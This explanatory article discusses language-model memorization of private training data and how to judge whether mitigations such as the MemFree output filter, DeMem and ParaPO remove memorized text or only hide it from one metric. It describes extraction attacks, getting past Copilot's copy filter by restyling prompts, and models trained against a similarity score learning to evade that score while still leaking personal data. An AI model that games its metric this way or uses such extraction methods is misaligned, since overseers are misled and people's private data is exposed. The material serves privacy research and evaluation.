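# Testing whether a privacy mitigation removes memorization from a language model or only hides it from one metric

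## Memorization in language models and the ways of reducing it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next piece of text well. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, facts and style, but it also retains particular passages from its training documents, sometimes closely enough to reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this memorization. It becomes a privacy problem when a passage contains somebody's email address, phone number or medical history. Developers have several kinds of countermeasure, or mitigation, but it is hard to tell whether one has worked, because a model that no longer produces a passage in one test may still produce it in another.

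### How a model produces text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A decoding rule then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the output can vary. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens.

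The chance that a model, sampled once from a prompt p, produces a given text y of n tokens is its generation probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding and sampling can give quite different estimates of how much a model has memorized. If each of a passage's 50 tokens is the most probable at its position, with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding produces the passage every time, while sampling produces it about once in 190 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If instead 49 of the tokens are nearly certain and one has a probability of 0.4, while another token has 0.6 at that position, greedy decoding never produces the passage, but sampling produces it in about 40% of attempts.

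### The standard extraction test

The usual test for memorization splits a passage of training text into a 50-token prefix and the 50-token suffix that follows it. The tester prompts the model with only the prefix and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. If these match the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. The model's score is the share of tested passages that are extracted.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined the test for prefixes of any length. In the paper's example, the training set contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if the model gives it as the most likely continuation of the first four words. The main experiments used suffixes of 50 tokens, about 25 words in the paper's data.

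*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as now the standard metric in research and in developers' release reports. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran it on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, the model reproduced 0.74% of the suffixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same 50-token split but counts near-verbatim matches as well as verbatim (exact) ones. A near-verbatim match is within an edit distance of 10% of the training text, where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. On average, the near-verbatim count was roughly 24 times the verbatim count.

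### What the weights hold and what comes out

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, thought that the two sides were not addressing each other's claims, and separated three terms. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means. The model regurgitates the data when it outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that a user deliberately causes by prompting. Memorization happens in training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone uses the model.

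The condition "by any means" is hard to check, so Cooper and colleagues describe memorization through probability. A model has memorized a training text if it assigns that text an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights hold information about that text in particular. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can measure this. Extraction means prompting the model to output memorized training text.

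A language model can store a text in its weights without ever outputting it. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer an imperfect analogy in Google Books, which stores complete scans but shows searchers only snippets, and never shows one page in ten even though those pages are also in the database. Carlini and colleagues measured how prompt length affects how much memorized text can be extracted from language models. With a model of 6 billion weights, prefixes of 50 tokens extracted 33% of the passages in their test set, and prefixes of 450 tokens extracted 65%. Both figures are far higher than a random sample would give, because they deliberately filled the set with repeated passages. The weights were the same in both runs, and a tester who stopped at 50 tokens would have missed about half of the passages that the longer prompts extracted.

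A model can leak private information without reproducing any training text. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If that data consists of one clinic's files, the presence of a person's record is itself sensitive.

### Personal data and the texts most at risk

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran a version of the standard test on personal data. They took 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection, and confirmed each by hand. They prompted the Pythia models, an open family trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens that preceded each item in its original document. The largest model they tried, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses. It completed phone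 numbers much less often, but was about five times as likely to produce the area code alone as the full number. Even a model with 160 million weights completed 2.7% of the items. Some addresses are easy to infer from a name and an employer in the prompt, so the figures may include good guesses. On the other hand, writing the prompts required only knowledge of the preceding text.

Carlini and colleagues found that language models reproduce more memorized text as model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length increase. The share reproduced grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of each. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages reproduced. To check whether larger models were only better at predicting text in general, they also tested GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different collection. It completed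 about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a model of similar size that had been trained on them.

Those results depend on repetitions that happened to be in the data, whereas *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled the repetitions by inserting biographies and other texts into a training corpus at random, up to 256 times each. It trained models with and without the insertions. After 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights could pick out a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if the attacker already knew the rest. Accuracy fell significantly when the attacker knew only the name. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. In models with 1 billion weights, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no memorization that the tests could find by the end, while texts inserted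 only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

Repetition predicts leakage less well in fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a smaller set of data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a personal detail occurred in the fine-tuning data poorly predicted whether it leaked. An auditor who checks only the most repeated records may therefore miss others that leak.

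### Removal and hiding

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers often confuse removing the influence of chosen data from a model's weights with suppressing chosen content in its outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model may still hold the data even when its outputs appear free of it, and a model that was never trained on a particular phone number may still produce it because it has learned the format from other numbers.

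Nobody can look up a text in a model's weights as they would in a database, so removal and hiding have to be defined by test results. **Removal** means that no test available to the stated attacker obtains more about the text from the treated model than from a model that never saw it. **Hiding** means that the text no longer shows under the chosen test, but another test can still obtain or detect it. A model can guess a phone number it never saw, so producing the number counts against a mitigation only if the treated model does so more readily than the comparison model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run more tests than someone who can only send prompts to a chat service, so a mitigation may count as removal while the weights are private but as hiding once they are public.

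### Where mitigations act

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Deduplication deletes repeated passages, and scrubbing deletes or masks personal details. Scrubbing can fully remove memorization of a detail, because the model never trains on it, but only if the software finds every copy. Subramani and colleagues found that a set of detectors used to filter the training corpus for the first OLMo models could not recognize US phone numbers written with the country code. Deduplication greatly reduces memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. But deduplication leaves one copy of each passage, and near-copies if the matching is strict, so a low score afterwards can mean that the model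 still remembers a passage, but too weakly for a short prompt and greedy decoding to extract it. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also points out that deduplication cannot help once a model has been trained.

Differential privacy is applied during training and bounds how much any one record can change the distribution of trained models. The usual algorithm computes how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The strength of the bound is measured by a number called ε (epsilon). With ε = 2, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e², about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance called δ (delta). Google trained a model with 1 billion weights to this standard, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the prefix-suffix test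 on about a million training samples detected no memorization. Training this way also made the model much less accurate, with a score of 11% on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens. If a text occurs in only one sequence, the guarantee limits what the weights can hold about it, whatever test an attacker uses. If a text occurs in five sequences, ε rises fivefold to 10, and the resulting bound of e¹⁰, about 22,000, rules out very little. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Google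 has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that all these passages were in it. Still, the contrast suggests that the earlier result of zero was partly due to the choice of passages, since a uniform sample consists mostly of text that occurs once.

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if chosen data had not been in its training set. The sure way to do this is to train a new model without the data. This retrained model is the usual standard of comparison, but Bogen and colleagues note that retraining is often prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights. Gradient ascent, for example, runs the training step in reverse on the chosen text, so that the model predicts it less well. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, classifies gradient ascent as a method intended for removal rather than suppression. It may still only suppress the text,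 because a model can pass the prefix-suffix test if just one early token of the suffix becomes improbable. A prompt that supplies this token may bring back the rest.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, by rewarding some outputs over others. The DeMem method rewards continuations that differ from the training text. ParaPO, a related method described in the survey by Xiong and colleagues, trains the model to prefer a summary of a memorized passage to the passage itself. Such training could in principle erase the passage. It could also teach the model only to respond differently to familiar prompts, so that an unfamiliar prompt could still extract the passage. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does not target memorization, seems to erase little. In a study of code models cited in the same survey, data memorized during fine-tuning mostly remained memorized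 after this training.

The last place to act is the output, where a filter inspects text as the model generates it and blocks or changes whatever matches a list. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) introduces MemFree, which stops the model from completing word sequences found in its training data. Filters don't change the weights, so they can hide memorized text but not remove it. This matters more for open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter, while a company that keeps its weights private can filter every answer.

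## How a mitigation can pass its own test and still leak

Evaluations of mitigations usually report how much the similarity between the model's output and the true suffix has fallen. The score may fall because prompting extracts less of the text, or because the text comes out in a form that the score does not count, for instance with one word in ten changed. The output filter MemFree and the training method DeMem both did well on the scores they were designed to lower, and the published experiments are detailed enough to show how much those scores missed.

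### A filter that blocks every exact copy

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built MemFree to find out how much protection a perfect block on exact copying would give. A simpler filter would wait for the model to finish, compare the output with the training data, and discard it if it matched. But a model that is almost certain of a passage may produce it again at every attempt, and an output that starts with training text and then departs from it does not match as a whole. MemFree therefore checks each token before the model adds it:

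1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter joins this token to the nine before it, including tokens of the prompt, and looks up the ten-token sequence in a list taken from the training data.
3. If the sequence is not on the list, the model adds the token and goes on.
4. If it is on the list, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses again from the rest, until a token passes.

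MemFree blocks any token that would complete a sequence on its list, so the output can never contain a listed sequence. A passage whose sequences are on the list can therefore never count as extracted in the standard test.

MemFree stores the list as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags one that is not on the list. These false positives occur in about 1% of lookups and block some harmless tokens. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues listed only sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which cut the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. The filter is therefore not guaranteed to block rarer text, and a private person's phone number may well occur only once.

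The MemFree tests used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, at sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The test passages came from Carlini and colleagues' collection, which deliberately includes a high share of repeated text. With 50-token prompts and greedy decoding, the largest model completed more than 12,000 passages exactly. With MemFree on, it completed four, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not on MemFree's list.

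### How near copies got through

Similarity fell much less than the number of exact copies did. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The BLEU score between MemFree's outputs and the true suffixes stayed at about 0.6 regardless of model size.

The filter blocks ten-token sequences that appear in the training data. Once the model changes one token, every ten-token sequence that includes the change is probably new, so the next nine tokens can follow the training text exactly. If the model returns to the memorized passage at once, it only has to change every tenth token, so five changes are enough to get a 50-token suffix past the filter with the other 45 tokens intact. Counted in tokens, that is within the Gemma 3 report's 10% limit for near-verbatim copies. In the experiments, most outputs needed fewer than five changes.

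The changes were often trivial. In the examples Ippolito and colleagues print, the model writes "Wildife" for "Wildlife", lowercases a capitalized word, changes a singular to a plural, or replaces "said" with "answered". In 0.16% of cases the filter even raised the BLEU score by more than 0.1, presumably because rejecting one token moved the model from a wrong continuation to the right one.

They set the threshold for near copies at 0.75 because every output they inspected above it was unmistakably memorized. In models without the MemFree filter, they counted up to twice as many memorized passages with this threshold as with exact matching. They warn that the threshold may count too many passages or too few. Many of the closest copies that passed the filter were lists of numbers, which a model can continue without having memorized them.

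A stricter filter that checks shorter sequences would stop more near copies but would also block common phrases. Even at ten tokens, 89% of the reference summaries in a benchmark on US bills contained at least one blocked sequence, so a model running MemFree could not have produced those summaries word for word. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, later tested MemFree on news articles and books with eight similarity measures and also found that it gave some protection but could not completely prevent copying.

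### The same gap in commercial products

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered a similar filter, which withheld suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues turned the filter on and gave Copilot the opening of a well-known public function, and Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they rewrote the opening in a different style, for instance with translated variable names, Copilot completed the same function in that style, and the output passed the filter because the characters no longer matched. Ordinary prompts taken from code that appears many times in public sometimes had the same result, because Copilot made small errors or changed the capitals and spacing.

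Changing the style of the prompt did not always extract memorized text. OpenAI's original GPT-3 closely continued 20 of 100 famous speeches when given the first 100 words of each, 14 when those words were in lower case, and none when they were in capitals. The Copilot results also date from 2022, when GitHub said it planned to keep developing the filter.

Filters of this type remained in use. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) inferred from OpenAI's responses that the company was running something equivalent to MemFree. The filter blocked verbatim copies of certain *New York Times* articles, even when the user supplied the text and asked the model to repeat it. A block therefore shows that the company has listed a text, but not whether the model has memorized it.

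### Training a model to paraphrase

DeMem changes the model's weights, so unlike a filter it could in principle remove memorized text. In *Preserving Privacy Through DeMemorization*, Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad (2023) gave the model a 50-token prefix from the Pile, had it generate the next 50 tokens, and rewarded it for differing from the true suffix. In their example, a model that has memorized "Alice Green lives at 187 Bob Street" learns to answer with "12 Red Street". They write that this works "without erasing the training sample from the LM's parameters". The method developed from experiments in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023).

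The reward has two parts:

reward = −BERTScore(generated suffix, true suffix) − 0.2 × KL

BERTScore uses another language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Without the KL penalty, the model could most easily differ from the true suffix by outputting nonsense, such as blank spaces. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to make higher-reward outputs more probable.

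Kassem and colleagues trained on 13,500 passages from a set that other researchers had chosen for being easy to extract, and tested on 1,500 more. They measured the result with SacreBLEU, a standardized form of BLEU scored from 0 to 100, and reported 100 minus the score, so higher numbers mean less resemblance to the training text. The table gives the averages for GPT-Neo.

| Model size | Prompt length | Before DeMem | After DeMem |
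|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 50 tokens | 59 | 67 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 50 tokens | 33 | 52 |
| 2.7 billion weights | 50 tokens | 27 | 50 |
| 2.7 billion weights | 150 tokens | 10.55 | 32.66 |

For the largest model, the number of near copies (a SacreBLEU score of 75 or more) fell from 1,036 to 321. If that count covers all 1,500 test passages, the share fell from 69% to 21%. Kassem's earlier paper reports the same two counts for a version with a better average, 62 instead of 50, so the counts may belong to that version. General ability hardly changed, with average accuracy on eight benchmarks going from 52.7% to 52.5%, whereas unlearning by gradient ascent reduced it to between 40% and 50%.

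The improvement is real, but even after DeMem, the output of the model with 2.7 billion weights resembled the training text more closely than that of the untreated model with 125 million. A longer prompt also undid most of the gain. With 100 more tokens of context, the treated model scored 33, not far above the 27 it scored with the short prompt before treatment.

Kassem and colleagues were right to include that longer prompt. They also scored the model on passages not used in training, so DeMem must have done more than suppress a fixed set of suffixes. And they trained against one metric and measured with another, which makes a large difference. In their earlier experiments with the smallest model, training directly against SacreBLEU brought the result to 83, compared with 68 after the same amount of training against BERTScore. SacreBLEU was still not fully held-out, because they used it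 to choose between rewards and to decide how long to train.

Kassem and colleagues also did not report how often the true suffix would appear in repeated samples, or what an attacker could extract with prompts designed against DeMem. They had no model that had never seen the passages, so we don't know what such a model would score. An average score of 50 can also hide long exact copies. In one of their printed examples, the treated model copied the first 19 words of a website's disclaimer before diverging, and the output scored 53.

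### What training against one score rewards

Kassem observed that early in training, the model produced the true suffix in all capitals or all lower case, which did not reduce the measured similarity. It then changed single words or numbers, later several words, and eventually whole phrases. After too much training, it repeated the same word or produced strings of question marks. Each stage was a way to earn more reward, but only some would have protected anyone's data.

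The problem is a general one. Let *m* be the similarity score that a mitigation lowers. Training against *m* rewards every output with a low *m*, whether or not that output gives away the protected information. Among outputs with the same *m*, the KL penalty favors those that the original model already considered probable. If training of this kind ran to its ideal end point, with the penalty in its usual form, each output would have

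new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−*m*/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty, 0.2 in DeMem. Two outputs with the same *m* keep their original odds, even if one contains a secret and the other does not.

Suppose a model has memorized "My phone number is 555-6789". When prompted with the first four words, it gives the exact number in 90% of samples, the same number with the digits spelled out in 2%, and some other number in 8%. Suppose also that *m* is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for everything else. Training with β at 0.2 reduces exact copies to 6% of samples, while the spelled-out number rises to 19% and other numbers to 75%. Leakage as measured by *m* falls from 90% to 6%, but the model still reveals the number in 25% of samples, down from 92%. Further training against exact copies cannot reduce the total below 20%, because one in five of the outputs that are not exact copies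 spells out the number.

So training against *m* can greatly reduce leakage and still make the reduction look larger than it is. How much larger depends partly on what the original model does after a changed word. If it tends to return to the memorized passage, near copies are among its most probable alternatives, and the KL penalty favors them. MemFree's results suggest that models often return. If the text after a changed word is usually quite different from the passage, the drop in *m* reflects the reduction in leakage about accurately. The formula also describes an ideal end point, and DeMem's training was short, so its models probably stopped well before it.

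Similar wording is also a poor guide to harm for personal data, because a score averaged over a whole passage gives little weight to the few tokens that matter. Kassem gives the example of a sentence with a person's name, address and phone number. If the model changes only the street name, the result has a SacreBLEU score of 85 and the phone number is intact. A sentence with the right street and a wrong phone number would score about as high but protect the number.

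### When a lower score does mean less leakage

A fall in *m* is good evidence that a mitigation removed memorization if *m* counts every form in which the information would still be useful to an attacker. It is also better evidence if the mitigation limits what the model learns instead of teaching it to respond differently. A change in behavior alone can produce even a very low score on passages outside the mitigation's training data.

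*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, to make the model prefer a paraphrase to the memorized passage. In another version, the training prompt contained either "Copying: No", with the paraphrase preferred, or "Copying: Yes", with the original preferred. The researchers then tested the model on other passages from the web, and counted a passage as reproduced if the output shared more than half of its wording, in order. The model reproduced 0.1% of the passages under "Copying: No" and 14.4% under "Copying: Yes", compared with 19.9% before training. This version deliberately kept the passages available, so the result does not prove that the standard version keeps them too. But a tester who tried only "Copying: No" would have found almost no memorization, even though the weights still held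 much of the text.

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* inserts a trained layer just before the model's output step and leaves everything else frozen, so the method, like a filter, can only hide memorized text. One test counted the passages of a Harry Potter novel that Llama 3.1 8B would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1%. The new layer reduced the count from 15 to 1 with 50-token prompts, but only from 320 to 163 with 80-token prompts, though the longer prompts also left just 20 tokens to reproduce instead of 50. An ordinary trained layer in the same position, added as a control, achieved most of the same reduction (to 2 and 187). The paper describes its result as reduced extractability, not removal.

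The goldfish loss, from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024), leaves a random subset of tokens out of the loss calculation during training, so that the model does not memorize them and cannot reproduce a complete passage without a break. The method does not train against a similarity score, so a fall in such a score is more convincing evidence of reduced memorization than it would be for DeMem. But the model still trains on all the other tokens, and an exact-match test alone could not measure how much of the rest of the passage it had memorized.

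A low similarity score can also mislead when a model's outputs are repetitive, because repetition alone can keep the score low. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that similarity to the training text stayed at baseline however often a passage had occurred in training and however long the prompt was. The outputs were very repetitive under greedy decoding, so the developers repeated the test with another decoding strategy, and similarity still stayed at baseline. This is good evidence that the mitigation prevents verbatim recall.

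Under greedy decoding, the share of distinct tokens in the output still rose from 0.225 for passages the model had never seen to 0.313 for those it had seen most often. This difference does not reveal any passage, but it suggests that the weights still hold some information about the repeated passages that the similarity scores did not detect.

### Text that a model has only learned to avoid

DeMem and ParaPO both train on the protected text, as an example of what the model should not produce. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tests whether a model can leak text that training only ever penalized. It uses 2,560 random passwords, each 16 tokens long, with 26 possible tokens at each position.

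Roger first trained Pythia-160M to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used direct preference optimization to make 2,560 chosen passwords extremely improbable after that word. Finally, Roger trained the model to produce 95% of the chosen passwords after the word "reverse", while still penalizing all of them after "regular". The other 5% appeared in training only as passwords to avoid.

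After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those remaining passwords an average probability of about 4.3% over eight runs, which is 13% higher than the chance rate of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. This increase is far too small to recover a 16-token password, even though Roger measured it at the point in training where it was greatest. The effect appeared only in some models, only with half of the network frozen during part of the training, and only when the avoided passwords were less than a quarter of the total. Although it is not a practical attack, the effect is statistically significant and enough to refute the assumption.

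DeMem gives the model less opportunity to learn this way, because the true suffix enters training only through the reward. ParaPO is closer to Roger's experiment, since it supplies the memorized passage as the rejected text. Roger also points out a more direct risk. If training pushes the probability of a secret far below normal, anyone who can read the model's token probabilities may be able to find the secret by looking for abnormally unlikely tokens.

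## Deciding what the mitigation must withstand

The risk Roger points out exists only where attackers can read the model's token probabilities. Most users of a chat service can't, so whether the risk matters depends on whom the developer wants to protect the data from. An evaluator should settle such questions in writing before choosing a test. "The model no longer leaks personal data" is too vague to test, but this claim is testable: "A user of the chat service who knows a customer's name and employer, and who sends up to 10,000 prompts, is no more likely to obtain the customer's phone number than if the model had never seen it."

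### The parts of a claim

Anyone who claims that a mitigation works has to state what it protects. This may be an exact passage, a fact about a person, or the fact that somebody's record was in the training data. A newspaper suing over copied articles cares mainly about the wording. Leaking a phone number does the same harm in any wording, and for a clinic's patients, even the presence of a record is sensitive. Facts are harder to protect than passages because many sentences can reveal the same fact.

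The claim also has to describe the attacker. An ordinary user may receive private text by accident, without trying to extract it. A persistent user of the same interface rewrites prompts and asks repeatedly. Someone who holds the weights can also read the token probabilities, switch off any filter and fine-tune the model.

The Hubble experiments showed that attackers' prior knowledge also matters. In the standard extraction test, the attacker starts with 50 tokens of the original document. This is realistic for a news article, whose opening anyone can look up, but less so for a private email.

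The number of queries matters because small chances add up. A phone number that appears in one sample per thousand is fairly safe from someone who queries the model once, but not from someone who uses a script to query it 10,000 times.

### One filter, several verdicts

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on old emails, one of which contains the phone number of a customer called Maria Keller. The company adds a filter like MemFree, which stops the chatbot from outputting any ten-token sequence that occurs in the emails.

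If the company claims only that the chatbot will never output ten consecutive tokens of an email, the filter is adequate no matter how often users ask.

The filter is a weak basis for claiming that users can't obtain Maria's number. In many models a phone number takes up fewer than ten tokens, so the filter catches it only when it appears with the surrounding words from the email. If a user asks for the number directly, the chatbot can give it in a new sentence that the filter doesn't match. The company could add the number itself to the list, but the chatbot might still write the digits as words.

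If the company claims that nobody can find out whether Maria ever wrote to it, the filter does harm. An attacker can ask the chatbot to repeat a distinctive sentence that her email might contain. If the filter cuts the sentence off, the email was probably in the training data. The filter also offers no protection if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without it.

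Developers and privacy advocates disagree about filters for this reason. According to *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, a consultation document from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, developers mainly argued that retraining a model to erase somebody's data would be impractical or technically infeasible. They wanted to handle erasure in the application, particularly with output filters. Civil society groups replied that if developers cannot uphold people's rights over their data, developing and deploying the models is unlawful.

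### What models reproduce when nobody attacks them

Most memorization tests measure what a model can be made to reproduce. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) calls this the model's capability and compares it with the model's propensity, which is what it reproduces when nobody is trying to extract anything. The paper's framework, PropMe, measures both on the same model and training data.

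The method requires models whose entire training data is public, and Barmina and colleagues used three. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text and one-third text from the original corpus. OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. They tested DFM Decoder on both its Danish and its English data, so there were four pairs of model and corpus.

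Each pair went through five settings. In the attack, the model received the first 50 tokens of a training document. In the other four, it received nothing, a common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, or a sentence from an unseen source that resembled the training data. The researchers removed any prompt sentence that occurred in the training data, so that no ordinary prompt could accidentally become an attack. They then sampled 10,000 outputs per setting, each up to 256 tokens, and searched the whole training corpus for matches. The table shows how often an output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, with ranges covering the four pairs.

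| What the model received | Outputs with a long copy | Prompts with a long copy in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% | – |

The models produced far fewer long copies when prompted with ordinary sentences than they did under attack. However, OLMo 3 produced a long copy in 41.4% of outputs when it received no prompt, more than four times its rate under attack. Most of the text the models copied without a prompt was repeated boilerplate, such as software licenses, code and templates, which is rarely private. But in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, Comma copied a long passage that occurs only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% under attack.

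The choice of ordinary inputs can therefore determine the result. An earlier version of the paper compared the attack with generic and dataset-specific prompts and concluded that propensity scores "remain low overall". The current version limits that conclusion to natural sentences.

To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues turn any leakage measure between 0 and 1 into a propensity score:

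propensity score = leakage in ordinary use / (leakage in ordinary use + leakage under attack)

A score of 0.5 means both settings leak equally. One leakage measure is near-verbatim recall, the average share of a matching training document that an output reproduces in long, nearly exact blocks. On this measure, natural sentences scored between 0.02 and 0.20. OLMo 3 had a recall of 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 under attack, which gives a score of 0.74.

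The score alone is a poor measure of a mitigation. Suppose a model leaks in 2% of ordinary outputs and 10% of attacks, for a score of 0.17. A mitigation that cuts only the attack rate, to 2%, raises the score to 0.5, even though neither leak rate has risen. A mitigation that cuts both rates tenfold leaves the score unchanged. Barmina and colleagues warn that the score is relative, and they always report both underlying values beside it.

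Their results for DFM Decoder also show that a change in behavior can look like forgetting. Without a prompt, only 1.9% of its outputs contained a long copy from the English corpus, mainly because the model now mostly wrote Danish. Prompting it with a single common English word raised the figure to 6.5%, compared with 10.9% for Comma. Under attack, the gap narrowed further, with 11.4% for DFM Decoder and 13.6% for Comma.

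All three are base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial products. The ordinary inputs are also not a sample of what people type. For example, users often name a document's title or author, but PropMe has no such prompts.

### Choosing between propensity and capability

A company that keeps its weights private has good reason to measure propensity. Leaks in ordinary use reach people who never asked for the text, and they don't require an attacker who knows how a document begins. At the lowest rate in the table, 0.4%, a million outputs would include 4,000 long copies. Attack tests can miss such leaks because they usually check only whether the model continues the prompted document correctly. In PropMe, the model correctly continued the prompted document for 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs under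 attack, and most of the long copies came from other documents.

But an average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what someone can extract by choosing prompts deliberately. Such a person can also extract more by persisting, as the last column of the table shows. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control what counts as ordinary use, or withdraw the model if somebody finds a better attack. A claim about an open model must therefore rest on capability. For a private service, it makes sense to report both capability and the rate in ordinary use, since a low rate doesn't protect a customer whose former partner is looking for their address.

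Even a capability test doesn't measure the worst case unless the tester tries hard to extract memorized text. PropMe's attack used randomly chosen documents and a prompt of fixed length, whereas a real attacker would pick the most promising documents and vary the prompt.

### Whether memorization is the main threat

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that the field worries too much about memorization. They say that the text that models reproduce from pretraining (their initial training on general text) is often already public, and that other privacy harms are more pressing. Providers can expose stored conversations, AI agents with access to a user's files can pass them on to strangers, and models can infer where somebody lives from an innocuous photo or gather scattered facts about them from the web. In one example, ChatGPT's deep research tool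 found the name of a person's cat in a comment buried in a web page, the kind of detail people use to recover passwords.

Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% concerned either memorization or cryptographic protection of chats, while less than 8% concerned inference, leaks through agents or the gathering of public facts. This supports their complaint that these threats are neglected, though the 92% combines two topics, and a count of papers can't show which threat does the most damage.

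A memorization test covers only one route to a person's data. Removing the cat's name from the weights would have made no difference, because the tool looked it up. A company that promises its service won't reveal a fact has to test the search tools and stored files as well as the model.

Mireshghallah and Li's argument is strong for widely copied web pages, but much weaker for the private records that mitigations most need to protect. They report that by September 2025 the major providers trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out. Those conversations were never public, and they list regurgitation of them as a threat. Medical files used to fine-tune a model are not public either. Even public text can become private again when its author deletes the page, while a model trained on it may keep a copy.

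### A legal standard that names the attacker's means

European privacy law also makes the answer depend on what an attacker can do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be so unlikely as to be insignificant for every person in the training data:

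- that somebody extracts their personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that somebody obtains it through queries, "intentionally or not"

Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Those means depend on the training data, how the developer releases the model, the other information an attacker could get, the cost and time of getting it, and the available technology. A public model may need to resist more attacks than one that only employees can use. Even if the weights are private, the assessment must cover unintended disclosure of the model.

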